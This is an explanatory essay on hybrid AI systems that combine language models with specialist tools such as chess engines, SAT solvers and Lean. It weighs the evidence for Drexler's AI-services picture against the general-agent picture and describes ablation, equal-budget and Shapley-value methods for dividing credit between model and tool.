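# Language models with specialist tools: evidence for AI services or for general agents?

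## What is a hybrid of a general model and a specialist tool?

A hybrid system uses both a general language model and at least one specialist tool to produce an answer. The general model is a large language model trained on broad data and used for many unrelated tasks. A specialist tool is a program or trained model for one kind of problem, such as playing chess, satisfying a set of scheduling constraints or proving theorems in a formal language. Many of the strongest AI results come from hybrids. Hybrids are also part of a debate about whether advanced AI will consist of many bounded systems working together or single general systems that use tools. Whether a hybrid is evidence for either view depends on which parts of the task its model and tools each perform.

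### Language models, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines it as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The model generates a paragraph, a program or a proof by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it to the sequence and repeating the process.

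That function cannot run a program, look up a fact or move a piece on a board. The harness, which is the code around the model, does these things by running the model in a loop, offering it tools and returning their results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. Liu gives much the same definition but counts the tools as parts of the harness, along with memory files and role descriptions. Counting them this way is reasonable when building an agent, but for working out where an answer came from, it is better to distinguish the chess engine from the code that connects it to the model.

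The connecting code can matter a good deal, even without a specialist tool. Liu describes a harness called Rethlas, in which one language model agent writes a candidate proof and another, with a fresh context, referees it. The loop repeats until the referee reports no errors or gaps. On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu worked on several of the systems in these comparisons and selected the cases, so they are not an estimate of how much a harness usually adds.

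A tool call is a piece of structured text in the model's output that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts, and later the result, but never the tool's code. The harness sends the question and the tool descriptions to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool call.

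*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that connects a language model to Lc0, an open-source chess engine, through a harness with six tools. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why capturing on d4 with the knight is a blunder.

The model first writes two requests to a tool named "analyze" and stops. The harness then runs Lc0 on the position. Unless the model requests otherwise, Lc0 searches 800 nodes (roughly, 800 positions) and reports the three best lines of play. The harness converts the engine's coordinates, such as "e2e4", into ordinary chess notation and adds the best move, the lines and a score for each to the model's context. The model then writes an answer that cites a queen check on a5 and a queen capture on g5. If the model had tried to play an illegal move on the board, the harness would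 have returned an error message and the model could have tried again.

In this exchange, the engine calculated the variations. The model turned an English question into suitable requests and turned the resulting lines into an explanation. Most hybrids pass only text between their parts, but Harini and colleagues also give their main model 32 vectors computed from the engine's internal state, because they think a text summary loses much of what the engine has worked out.

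A model may also have been trained to use a particular tool. Anthropic publishes standard formats for common tools, such as a command line or a text editor, and reports that it optimized Claude, its language model, on thousands of successful runs with exactly those formats. So when a model uses a tool well, an observer cannot always tell whether it is relying on the tool's description or on earlier training with the tool.

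### What the tools do

A chess engine takes a position and returns moves with evaluations. It searches possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. *ChessArena* (2025), a test of language models at chess, used the engine Stockfish to estimate a win rate for every legal move in a position, and counted the moves with the three highest rates as "top moves". The engine Lc0 first uses a neural network to assign each legal move a probability and a value, then revises those numbers as it searches, and like Stockfish it does not explain its moves in words.

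A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Suppose Ana and Ben may each give a talk on Monday. At least one of them must speak, they cannot both speak, and if Ana speaks then Ben must too. The solver returns the only schedule that works, in which Ben speaks and Ana doesn't. If we add the condition that Ben speaks only if Ana does, the solver reports that no schedule works. Two variables allow only four combinations, but each additional variable doubles the number. Good solvers can still handle some practical problems with a million variables because they rule out almost all combinations without checking each one.

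An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") accepts richer conditions, about numbers, arrays or fixed-length strings of bits. Microsoft Research's *Z3*, a widely used example, combines several specialized engines, including ones for arithmetic and strings. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that the power of such solvers is limited to the kinds of logic they support and does not extend to theorem proving in general. A person or a model therefore has to state the problem in a form that the solver accepts.

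A code interpreter runs a program and returns its output or error message. A model that has to add up 4,000 invoices can write a short program instead of predicting the total token by token. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists three things code offers a model that prose does not: a machine can execute it, the harness can inspect its intermediate steps, and the program's state persists from one step to the next. An interpreter does not fit the definition of a specialist tool well, because a program can be written for any subject.

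A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, the proof assistant that comes up most often in recent AI work, at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to its reference manual, Lean has a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. Lean also has a large body of automation outside the kernel, made up of tactics, which are small programs that construct pieces of a proof. A faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

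The kernel verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. As Jiang and colleagues stress, it does not verify that the statement matches the intended problem. Mismatches arise during formalization, the translation of a problem or proof from ordinary language into a language that a machine can check. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a textbook exercise can produce a different exercise with a valid proof.

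### Finding and checking

Some tools find answers, and others only check them. In the example of the two speakers, finding a schedule means searching through combinations, while checking a proposed one means reading through the list of conditions once. With a thousand speakers, the search may be very hard, but the check still takes only one pass through the list.

Lean's tactic "bv_decide", which proves statements about strings of bits, shows the two activities side by side. According to Lean's documentation, it assumes that the statement is false, turns that assumption into a large yes-or-no formula and passes the formula to a SAT solver named CaDiCaL. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, those values are a counterexample and the tactic stops. If no such values exist, the solver writes a proof of this, and a separate program, which Lean's developers have proved sound, checks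 the proof line by line. A companion tactic, "bv_check", reads the same kind of proof from a file, so it needs no solver on the machine and works equally well wherever the proof came from.

A chess engine and a SAT solver are finders, and Lean's kernel is a checker. A trained prover, a model trained specifically to find formal proofs, is a finder whose proofs the same kernel checks. "The model used Lean" is ambiguous because Lean includes tactics that search for proofs as well as a kernel that only checks them. A code interpreter can be either a finder or a checker, since the program it runs may search for a solution or only test one. Even a chess engine acts as a checker if the model picks a move first and the engine only scores it. Whether a tool is a finder or a checker therefore depends more on how a particular system uses it than on the tool itself.

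How much credit the tool gets depends on whether it finds the answer or only checks it. If it finds the answer, much of the substance came from the tool, and the general model may have done little more than pass the question along. If it only checks the answer, all the ideas came from somewhere else.

A checker can make a system far more useful without supplying any mathematics. Suppose that a model proves a certain theorem correctly once in fifty attempts. Two hundred independent attempts then include at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, and a checker will pick it out. Without a checker, an attempt chosen at random would be correct 2 per cent of the time. Liu describes a family of systems, including AlphaEvolve, in which the model proposes solutions and a program scores them, and observes that they work best when the objective is a number that a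 computer can calculate. A checker's error messages can also guide the next attempt, which helps a little with finding a solution.

### Three arrangements

The same parts can be combined in different ways. In the chess example, a general model calls a specialist chess engine. The model's output determines whether the engine runs, on which position and how often, and the model writes the final answer.

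A specialist system can also use a general model for a subtask, usually formalization, which means translating mathematics into a formal language. A prover that works in a formal language needs many formal problems to train on, but far more problems exist in English. Jiang and colleagues trace this use of general models back to early work in which language models translated mathematical statements into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant, and the translations became training data for provers. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's trained prover, learned from problems that a language model had translated into Lean. A general model used this way does not choose which theorem the prover tries to prove, and it may not be used at all when the prover runs.

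Engineers can also join the model and the tool in a fixed pipeline. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes workflows in which developers set the order of steps in advance, so the model performs its own step but does not control the rest. *SPL* (2026) discusses one example, LLM+P, in which a language model translates a planning problem from English into a formal planning language, a planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a similar commercial system, in which several models translate text into logic so that the system can test it against a written policy.

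The boundaries between these arrangements are blurry. *SPL* also describes a system in which the model builds up its input to a solver through a series of tool calls. That looks closer to the chess example than to a pipeline, yet *SPL* likens it to LLM+P because the model calls the solver as a black box. Sometimes the difference is only a setting. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that the model decides by default when to call tools and how many to call, but that a developer can require it to call one particular tool or forbid it to call any. A developer who requires the solver call on every question has built something close to a pipeline, even though the same model could decide when to call the solver.

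### What is in dispute

In Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (the services picture), general capability comes from many bounded, task-focused systems that people can combine. In the general-agent picture, advanced capability will be concentrated in single general systems that pursue goals and use tools as means. Both pictures fit the system that explained the knight blunder. On the services reading, a bounded chess engine and a bounded explainer each did one job, and ordinary code connected them. On the general-agent reading, one model took in a question, sought out the information it lacked and produced the answer, much as a person does with a calculator. Harini and colleagues emphasize that neither part could have done its task alone, but both pictures allow for that. The existence of a hybrid is therefore not enough to favour either picture. Evidence that could do so has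 to come from inside the system, showing how much of the result disappears without each part and whether the model, the specialist or the engineers determine what happens next.

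## What did the services picture and the general-agent picture predict?

Both pictures predate capable language models. Eric Drexler circulated the documents behind the services picture between late 2016 and late 2018, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published them as one report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. The case for the general-agent picture is spread across critics' replies to Drexler in January 2019 and an older essay against "tool AI". Nobody in this debate set out to forecast hybrids, so most predictions about them have to be inferred from broader claims.

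### Drexler's report

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He starts from what companies already offered, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, and calls each one a service. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an online reference entry, defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time".

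A bounded task can require very broad knowledge. Drexler's main example is a translation system with superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. That knowledge would improve its translations, but the system would still only translate. A language model trained on most of the internet can therefore count as a service, and the breadth of its knowledge alone is not evidence against Drexler's view.

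Drexler argues that bounded services add up to general intelligence because developing a new service is itself a task. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also gradually automate AI research, since the parts of it that people still do are human tasks. The collection of services will then be able to produce a system for any new demand. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

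Drexler expects the parts to stay specialized for the same reasons that firms employ specialists. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These fields hardly depend on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and whoever coordinates the departments needs to know only a little of each field. Drexler thinks machine learning faces similar constraints. He expects diminishing returns from extending one system to cover all human knowledge, and finds it hard to imagine what generalization by a single system could mean on that scale.

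His most striking evidence is a 2017 translation network by Shazeer and colleagues. It contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a managing component that sent each sentence fragment to several of them. During training the experts came to specialize in narrow points of syntax and meaning, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in model capacity. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but weaker evidence for the services picture. The engineers trained all the experts together inside one system and did not assign their specialities, so a supporter of general agents could cite the same network.

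If the parts are narrow, the system needs a way to match each task to the right one. Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space of many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Services are tiles that cover regions of this space, and broader services are larger tiles. The system turns a request into a vector (a list of numbers) and finds the service whose vector is closest in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For a request at (0.8, 0.6), a service at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match, while a service at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 and is irrelevant. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions, and Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

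A request that no existing service covers goes to a slower service that trains a new model for it. If that fails, the request goes to a still slower and more expensive service that does AI research. Drexler argues that if requests are matched well to services, broadening any single model is less urgent. He allows that some other mechanism might do the matching better. In the hybrids described earlier, a language model does it by reading descriptions of the available tools.

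The report's argument against single general agents is mainly economic. Drexler argues that buyers want a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for, and that they care far more about the scope, quality and cost of the service than about whether an agent with open-ended aims provides it. This is his reply to the many people who expect someone to build such agents because nothing else would be as useful. In his view, no particular service needs every competence, and services that develop other services already provide a way to add competences when new demands arise. A general agent would pack the same functions into one opaque system, which would make them harder to build, test and align with human goals. Drexler still thinks people will probably build one unless someone actively prevents it, because so many of them want to.

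One short paragraph of the report comes close to describing today's hybrids. Drexler writes that neural networks will be able to use conventional software for physical models, image rendering and symbolic mathematics much as people do, through interfaces "that are, at worst, like those we use today". He reasons that neural networks learn and perceive well but often struggle with logic and even counting, which are trivial for conventional software. He also expected developers to combine the two more as AI moved from research into products, since researchers prefer simple, novel systems while engineers build complicated ones out of reliable parts.

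### The case for general agents

Drexler's economic argument assumes that packing many functions into one agent costs something and gains little. His opponents think it gains a great deal.

The oldest version of their case, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was already online in 2017. It answers Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should resemble Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. Gwern's economic objection is that the person in the loop becomes the bottleneck. If human approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the human.

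Gwern's main example, "advanced chess", is itself a hybrid in which a human plays with the help of an engine. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose among moves that engines suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. Gwern presents this as a story about taking people out of the loop. The general partner also lost its value as the specialist improved, which is the reverse of what the general-agent picture suggests for language models and their tools. The comparison is limited, though, because grandmasters did not improve as fast as language models do.

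The essay's other argument is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. Such a system can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult external software or a database, and all of these choices also make it better at answering questions. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent does as well as a tool if it declines to act, and better where acting helps. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is useless.

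So Gwern also predicted hybrids. In his version, calling a chess engine is one of many actions a general system takes to make itself more capable. But Gwern was arguing against AI that only gives advice, and Drexler's services include self-driving cars and other systems that act. The bottleneck argument gives a strong reason to expect less human approval, but no particular reason to expect fewer specialists.

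The objections that do bear on specialists come from the AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler. Ngo is sympathetic to the claim that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system with superhuman abilities across the board. But he argues that, after that point, powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones will be hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

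Ngo's central reason is that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He cannot see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another service that writes essays. He accepts that systems may have modules, but he expects a system to be uncompetitive if people specify, or even understand, its modules' roles and interfaces, because learned structures were already beating designed ones on simpler tasks in 2019. He adds that CAIS needs each service to perform a specific, known task, because otherwise any part that did useful computation would count as a service, including each lobe of the human brain.

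That last remark can be tested. A chess engine or a SAT solver has a specific, known task, and people can read its output. Hybrids built from such tools therefore have the kind of modularity that Ngo expected to disappear. Where they outperform everything else, they are evidence against his view, at least on those tasks and for as long as the lead lasts.

Ngo also argues that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services turn out to need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient. A merged system that could also learn new tasks quickly, without retraining, would be the kind of general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. Ngo's other argument is that somebody or something has to combine the modules. He calls this the overseer, and thinks it would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry out and monitor its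 plans over long periods. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, so the dispute again depends on whether tasks can be divided.

### The replacement prediction

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary of Drexler's report on 8 January 2019 and exchanged emails with Drexler about it. In a comment under the summary, he described the exchange and predicted that, for any particular task, modular systems of services would come first and well-integrated systems would gradually replace them once there was enough computing power, data and model capacity.

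Shah based this mostly on the recent history of the field. In computer vision, language processing and robotics, performance had jumped when researchers replaced a series of hand-designed stages with one network trained from input to output. He also noted that people's intuitive understanding of one another is far better than the explicit theories of psychology, despite all the work put into those theories. He limited the claim to performance, and agreed that a structured system would cope better with inputs unlike those in its training.

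Drexler answered that training from input to output works for one narrow chain of steps but does not carry over to a wide range of different tasks. He argued that direct links between organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse, whoever or whatever is doing the work. Shah suspected that they look sparse only because human minds are limited, but admitted that he did not know how to argue the point further. I would give this disagreement much of the weight in the debate if either man had had evidence that could settle it.

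Two years later Shah restated the forecast more carefully. He claimed that the harder a task is, the more data, model capacity and compute an integrated system needs to overtake a structured one. In a given year, integrated systems therefore do better on easier tasks and structured systems do better on harder ones. As resources grow, integrated systems overtake structured ones on more tasks, while people find still harder tasks that only a structured system can manage. Shah expected this pattern to hold until AI reached roughly human level and a little beyond.

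If Shah is right, structured systems, including hybrids, will tend to do the most difficult things AI can do at any moment, so a record-breaking hybrid is not evidence against the general-agent picture. The informative test is whether a hybrid's lead over a general model working alone on a fixed task shrinks as general models improve. Even then, Shah gave no dates, so a defender can always say that general models are not yet large enough to beat a surviving specialist.

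Another participant in the 2019 discussion pointed out a middle option between modular and integrated systems, in which engineers train separate services together. For example, a shared language service could learn from the errors of both a translator and a keyboard corrector, so that it suits both. Shah agreed, and thought the main drawback would be that people could no longer understand what the services passed to one another. The chess hybrid whose language model receives vectors from inside the engine is a step in this direction.

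### After language models

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report and commented on most of its sections. He conceded that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, whereas language models are one general technology that provides many services, from translation to medical question answering to writing code. He also concluded that generality makes specialization easier, because a general model can readily be adapted to a particular role, which partly supports the report.

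Drexler's other concessions were larger. He had argued in the report that a single general agent would be more complicated than a set of services. He now wrote that language models significantly weakened this argument, though not decisively, because they show how broad abilities can fit into one system. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably develop them.

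He still expected that leading language models for general use would very likely employ several models working together, even for tasks that were mainly about language. The most versatile services would interpret what people wanted and coordinate other models. Over time, these services would become functionally equivalent to general agents that share human goals, but with an internal structure that people could more easily monitor and control. His review skipped a block of sections, including the one on neural networks using conventional software, so it left out what now looks like his best forecast about hybrids.

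Matthew Barnett thought the report needed a larger correction. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett (2023) read the report as describing a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. He thought this picture left out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to many uses.

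He explains the difference with invented prices. Suppose that automating any one task costs $1 trillion. A hundred tasks then cost $100 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost only $1.099 trillion. Many tasks are then automated at around the same time, and only a few firms can afford to build the model that everyone else depends on.

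Barnett still expected specialists, but for a different reason from Drexler's. A general model costs more to run, so a company that needs only translation will adapt the model, compress it and run the smaller version. Such specialists are made from the general model, mainly to save money. A model doing the work of a chief executive might have to stay as general as possible. Barnett's post does not discuss chess engines and solvers, which are not made from a general model.

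Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting that there would be millions of AIs and no single huge system acting as a unified entity. One commenter disagreed, arguing that copies of GPT-4 have the same memories and nearly the same values, and that nobody had doubted that AI systems could be copied. The commenter added that Drexler had described a world of services that people could combine like products, but the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett accepted that GPT-4's generality and lack of modularity counted against Drexler. He denied that the copies formed one entity, since they did not plan or coordinate with each other, and called GPT-4 a bounded service of the kind Drexler had in mind. The commenter replied that OpenAI sold it as a service for business reasons and that the trend was towards agents.

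The two largely agreed about what GPT-4 was but disagreed about which of its features mattered. The commenter seems to me to have the stronger argument on modularity, because a reader of the 2019 report would not have expected one model to translate, write code and answer medical questions. But they were arguing about GPT-4 by itself, and we cannot learn from that case whether specialist tools add anything to a model.

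Drexler has since put more emphasis on specialization. In the subtitle of a June 2025 article in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he wrote that in the emerging AI ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In early 2026, he wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components had become dominant and that orchestration, the coordination of those components, had become central. He sees this as the direction he had described. That is a fair description of the industry, but Gwern's argument also leads to general systems that call on outside software. And if a generalist counts as one more specialist, it is hard to name a hybrid that would count against the services picture. Ngo warned in 2019 that "service" might prove as fuzzy a notion as AGI.

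Readers still disagree about this later work. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay from 2026, includes the testable claim that coordinated small models outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. Some commenters replied that they did not understand one of Drexler's main formulas, that intelligence is a resource and not an entity. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, restates the case for the general-agent picture. It argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that laboratories want agents because their customers do. This argument is about behaviour, and a driven system could still depend on specialist tools for its results.

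### What each picture implies for hybrids

Much of what people now notice about hybrids fits both pictures. Drexler and Gwern both expected learning systems to use conventional software. Shah's version of the general-agent picture puts structured systems at the frontier of difficulty, as Drexler would. Users deal with what looks like a single assistant, but this also fits both pictures, because Drexler expected one service to give people a seamless interface to all the others. Since 2023 he has also expected a versatile model to do the coordinating. The pictures lead to different expectations on four points.

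One way the two pictures differ is in where a system's competence should come from. If Drexler's services picture is right, the specialist should supply much of the answer's quality, and removing it should make the system do much worse on the tasks the specialist was built for. Supporters of the general-agent picture expect the general model to account for most of the result, with tools saving time or preventing mistakes. A large drop in performance after removing a tool fits the services picture better, but only if the tool was finding answers and not just checking them.

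The two pictures also differ on whether specialists will keep adding value as general models improve. Drexler's argument from diminishing returns implies that they will, while Shah's forecast implies that their advantage on any fixed task will shrink and eventually vanish, as may already be happening with provers. Barnett's point about running costs complicates the comparison, since a specialist may stay in use only because it is cheaper. That outcome fits the division of labour Drexler predicted, but it doesn't show that general models are unable to do the task, so quality and cost need to be measured separately.

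The two pictures also differ on who decides which tools the system calls. In the 2019 report, coordination is a service like any other, with a bounded task and connections that people can inspect, and Drexler expected people to keep the important strategic decisions. Ngo's overseer has a wide view of the world and pursues plans over long periods. Drexler's update has narrowed this gap, so a general model choosing the tools is now weak evidence for either picture. The evidence favours services more clearly if developers have fixed the order of the calls in advance, and a general agent if the model works out for itself, over many steps, which tools it needs and what to do with the results.

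Finally, the pictures differ on who builds the tools. Drexler argues that development should be separate from use, because a translation service has no reason to include tools for developing AI, and a separate development process can test each product before anyone relies on it. Gwern and Ngo expect a capable agent to extend itself, by redesigning its own parts or by taking on a new task without waiting for someone to train a new service. A solver that specialists spent years improving, and that many different systems call, fits Drexler's account. Gwern and Ngo's account is a better fit when a general model writes a program during a task, uses it once and throws it away, although Drexler could describe writing the program as one more service.

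## How can credit be divided between a model and its tools?

To test where a hybrid system's competence comes from, or whether its specialist remains valuable, researchers need a way to divide credit for a result among the system's parts. They run each part alone, remove a part, replace a part with a weaker or more general one, or compare systems with equal budgets. These methods measure different things and can lead to very different conclusions about the same system.

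### Each part alone

In an invented example, a language model finds the best move in 10 of 100 chess positions alone and in 98 with a chess engine. The model's solo score shows what a user could get without the tool. This score is easy to obtain because a language model will attempt almost any task. Many specialist tools, such as SAT solvers, are harder to test alone because they accept problems only in their own format.

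A model and a tool can achieve far more together than their separate scores suggest. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in a formal language, with 16 attempts at each problem. The same model solved 71.2 per cent inside a search that builds proofs from lemmas and has a proof checker certify each one. A proof checker alone would also score zero. Some of the gain may come from extra compute, since a long search can use much more than 16 attempts do.

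Solo scores can also show that two parts do the same job. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, studied a version of Battleship in which the player can ask questions as well as shoot, and some of the answers are wrong. A program that tracked the probable positions of the ships and fired at the most likely square won 50.0 per cent of 54 games. Adding a planner, which scores each shot or question by how much it should narrow the possibilities, raised this to 74.1 per cent without any language model. The language model gpt-5-mini, playing with no such program, won 77.8 per cent. This was only two more games, so the two approaches performed about equally well.

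### Removing a part

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures how much performance drops. In the chess example, removing the engine lowers performance by 88 points. When a system has only two parts, removing one is the same as running the other alone. Google DeepMind did this with its geometry system, AlphaGeometry, by running the symbolic engine without the language model. When a system has more parts, an ablation measures what one part adds when all the others are present.

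Ablation is a poor guide when parts can substitute for one another. In Jung and Son's most elaborate system, a small language model could revise the plan when the program's confidence fell. It did so on 4.3 per cent of turns, and the system won one game fewer than a version that revised its plan by fixed rules. But gpt-5-mini played as well as the best program, so it would be wrong to conclude from this ablation that language models contribute nothing to Battleship. The study did not combine gpt-5-mini with the planner, so it cannot show whether a strong model and a good planner would do better together.

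*VERITAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that searches for Lean proofs. Removing its strategist, retriever, automation or search tree changed the total number of proved theorems by at most two, because the remaining parts offered other routes to a proof. That change is a net figure, since each removal lost up to five theorems and gained up to four others. Some parts affected cost more than success. When the system used GPT-6 Luna, removing the automation raised spending on the model by 22 per cent.

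An ablation also requires a part that researchers can remove without changing the others. Jung and Son point out that if a single call to a language model produces the beliefs, the plan and the revisions, deleting the instruction to plan will also change the beliefs and revisions. A chess engine behind an interface can be removed without this problem. Ablations therefore isolate the contribution of specialist tools more clearly than that of a general model's abilities, which may make the tools look like the better-established source of a result.

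The result of an ablation also depends on the model tested. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) let their agent delegate work to subagents and search an offline library of mathematics papers. *OEIS Open* (2026) had already tested both features on other conjectures, and neither improved accuracy. Adamczewski and Bloom kept them because future models might use them better.

### Replacing a part

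Removing the language model from a hybrid often leaves nothing that can read the question, so the score falls to zero. This drop exaggerates the model's importance if something much simpler could have read the question. In the chess example, suppose a short program can correctly convert 90 of 100 English descriptions into the engine's format. The engine would then score about 88, roughly 10 points lower than with the language model.

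Replacing a specialist with something more general bears more directly on the dispute between AI services and general agents, because it tests whether the task needs a specialist at all. *Eureka* (2026) describes a case in mathematics where a basic loop of a language model and Lean matched all nine successes of AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate agent, but cost more on the hardest problems.

A replacement can also work like a placebo in a drug trial. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave language models customer-service tasks, such as changing an order or arranging a refund. Some runs included a plan written for the task, while others included the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Across 265 pairs of runs matched by model and task, the success rate was 7.17 percentage points higher with the plans than with the shuffled text (90 per cent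 interval, 1.15 to 13.36). Matching the number of words helps separate the effect of a plan's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

In the same study, credit depends on what researchers score. After a model declared a task finished, a checker reviewed the end of the conversation and could reject the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. Because the checker ran after the work was over, it could not increase the number of tasks done correctly, so it gets no credit by that measure. But it cut the share of runs that ended with the system accepting a wrong result from 57 to 21 per cent. Much the same is true of a proof checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs.

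### Comparing at equal cost

A hybrid may beat a model working alone only because it uses more compute. If the hybrid calls the model fifty times, the model working alone should get a similar number of attempts for the comparison to be fair.

*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for systems that search for good computer programs. Several well-known systems keep an archive of earlier programs and put some of them into each prompt for the model to build on. Xu and colleagues gave every method the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a budget of 600,000 tokens (about four dollars) per problem. Every call counted toward that budget, including calls that produced no program. They tested the methods on 40 problems from programming contests.

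Xu and colleagues' version of ShinkaEvolve, an archive-based system, tested 27 programs per problem at about 22,000 tokens each and scored 1,402. A plainer method, which revised one program at a time using its test results, tested 54 at about 11,000 tokens each and scored 1,560. A third method wrote 96 separate programs and submitted the best without revising any. It scored 133 points below the plainer method. The test results were therefore useful for revising programs as well as for choosing the best one, while the archive did not help enough to make up for halving the number of programs tested. Xu and colleagues also report that a method they designed themselves did no better than plain revision, which makes their other results easier to believe.

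Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a similar conclusion with a budget of $20 per problem and models from one family. They tested a simple method that generated programs and then showed the model a random selection of those that ran. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the count of six is uncertain.

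These studies compare harnesses, not specialist tools, and comparing tools also requires deciding which costs to include. A chess engine is cheap to run because other people have already paid to develop it. The same is true of a language model, although its owners can spread the cost of training over many more uses. Xu and colleagues mention a rival system whose rules came from an automated design process that took about eight days, and the system's stated budget excludes that process. Someone choosing between finished systems can compare running costs alone, but someone deciding whether to build a new specialist also needs to include the cost of development. The decision to build is closer to what Drexler and his critics were arguing about.

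### The Shapley value

The losses from removing each part of a system separately need not add up to the system's score. If two parts are both essential, removing either one loses the whole score, so the losses add up to twice the total. The Shapley value, from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games, gives credits that do add up to the score. Each part's credit is its average contribution over all the orders in which the system could be assembled.

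Let v stand for the score that a set of parts achieves. With a model M and a tool T there are only two orders. If M comes first, it adds v(M) − v(none). If T comes first, M adds v(both) − v(T). The credit is the average:

credit to M = ½ [v(M) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(T)]

The formula for T is the same with M and T swapped. In the invented chess example, v(none) is 0, v(M) is 10 and v(both) is 98, while v(T) depends on the format of the positions. If they are in the engine's format, the engine alone scores 98. The model gets ½(10 − 0) + ½(98 − 98) = 5, and the engine gets ½(98 − 0) + ½(98 − 10) = 93. If the positions are in plain English, the engine cannot parse them and scores 0 alone. The model gets ½(10 − 0) + ½(98 − 0) = 54, and the engine gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(98 − 10) = 44.

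| Form of the positions | Engine alone | Credit to model | Credit to engine | Loss without model | Loss without engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already encoded | 98 | 5 | 93 | 0 | 88 |
| Plain English | 0 | 54 | 44 | 98 | 88 |

In the encoded version, either part could have earned 10 of the points alone, so each gets 5 of those, and the engine also gets the other 88. In the English version, the model gets the 10 points it can earn alone, and the two split equally the 88 that require both. The model, the engine and the chess are the same in both versions, so the model's credit rises from 5 to 54 only because the task now includes some reading. Credit therefore depends on how the task is presented, and a figure such as "the tool contributed 45 per cent" means little without a description of the input.

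*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for more than two parts. The gain from adding part i to a set S of other parts is multiplied by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, and part i's credit is the sum of these products over every possible S. Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number in S, and the multiplier is the fraction of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

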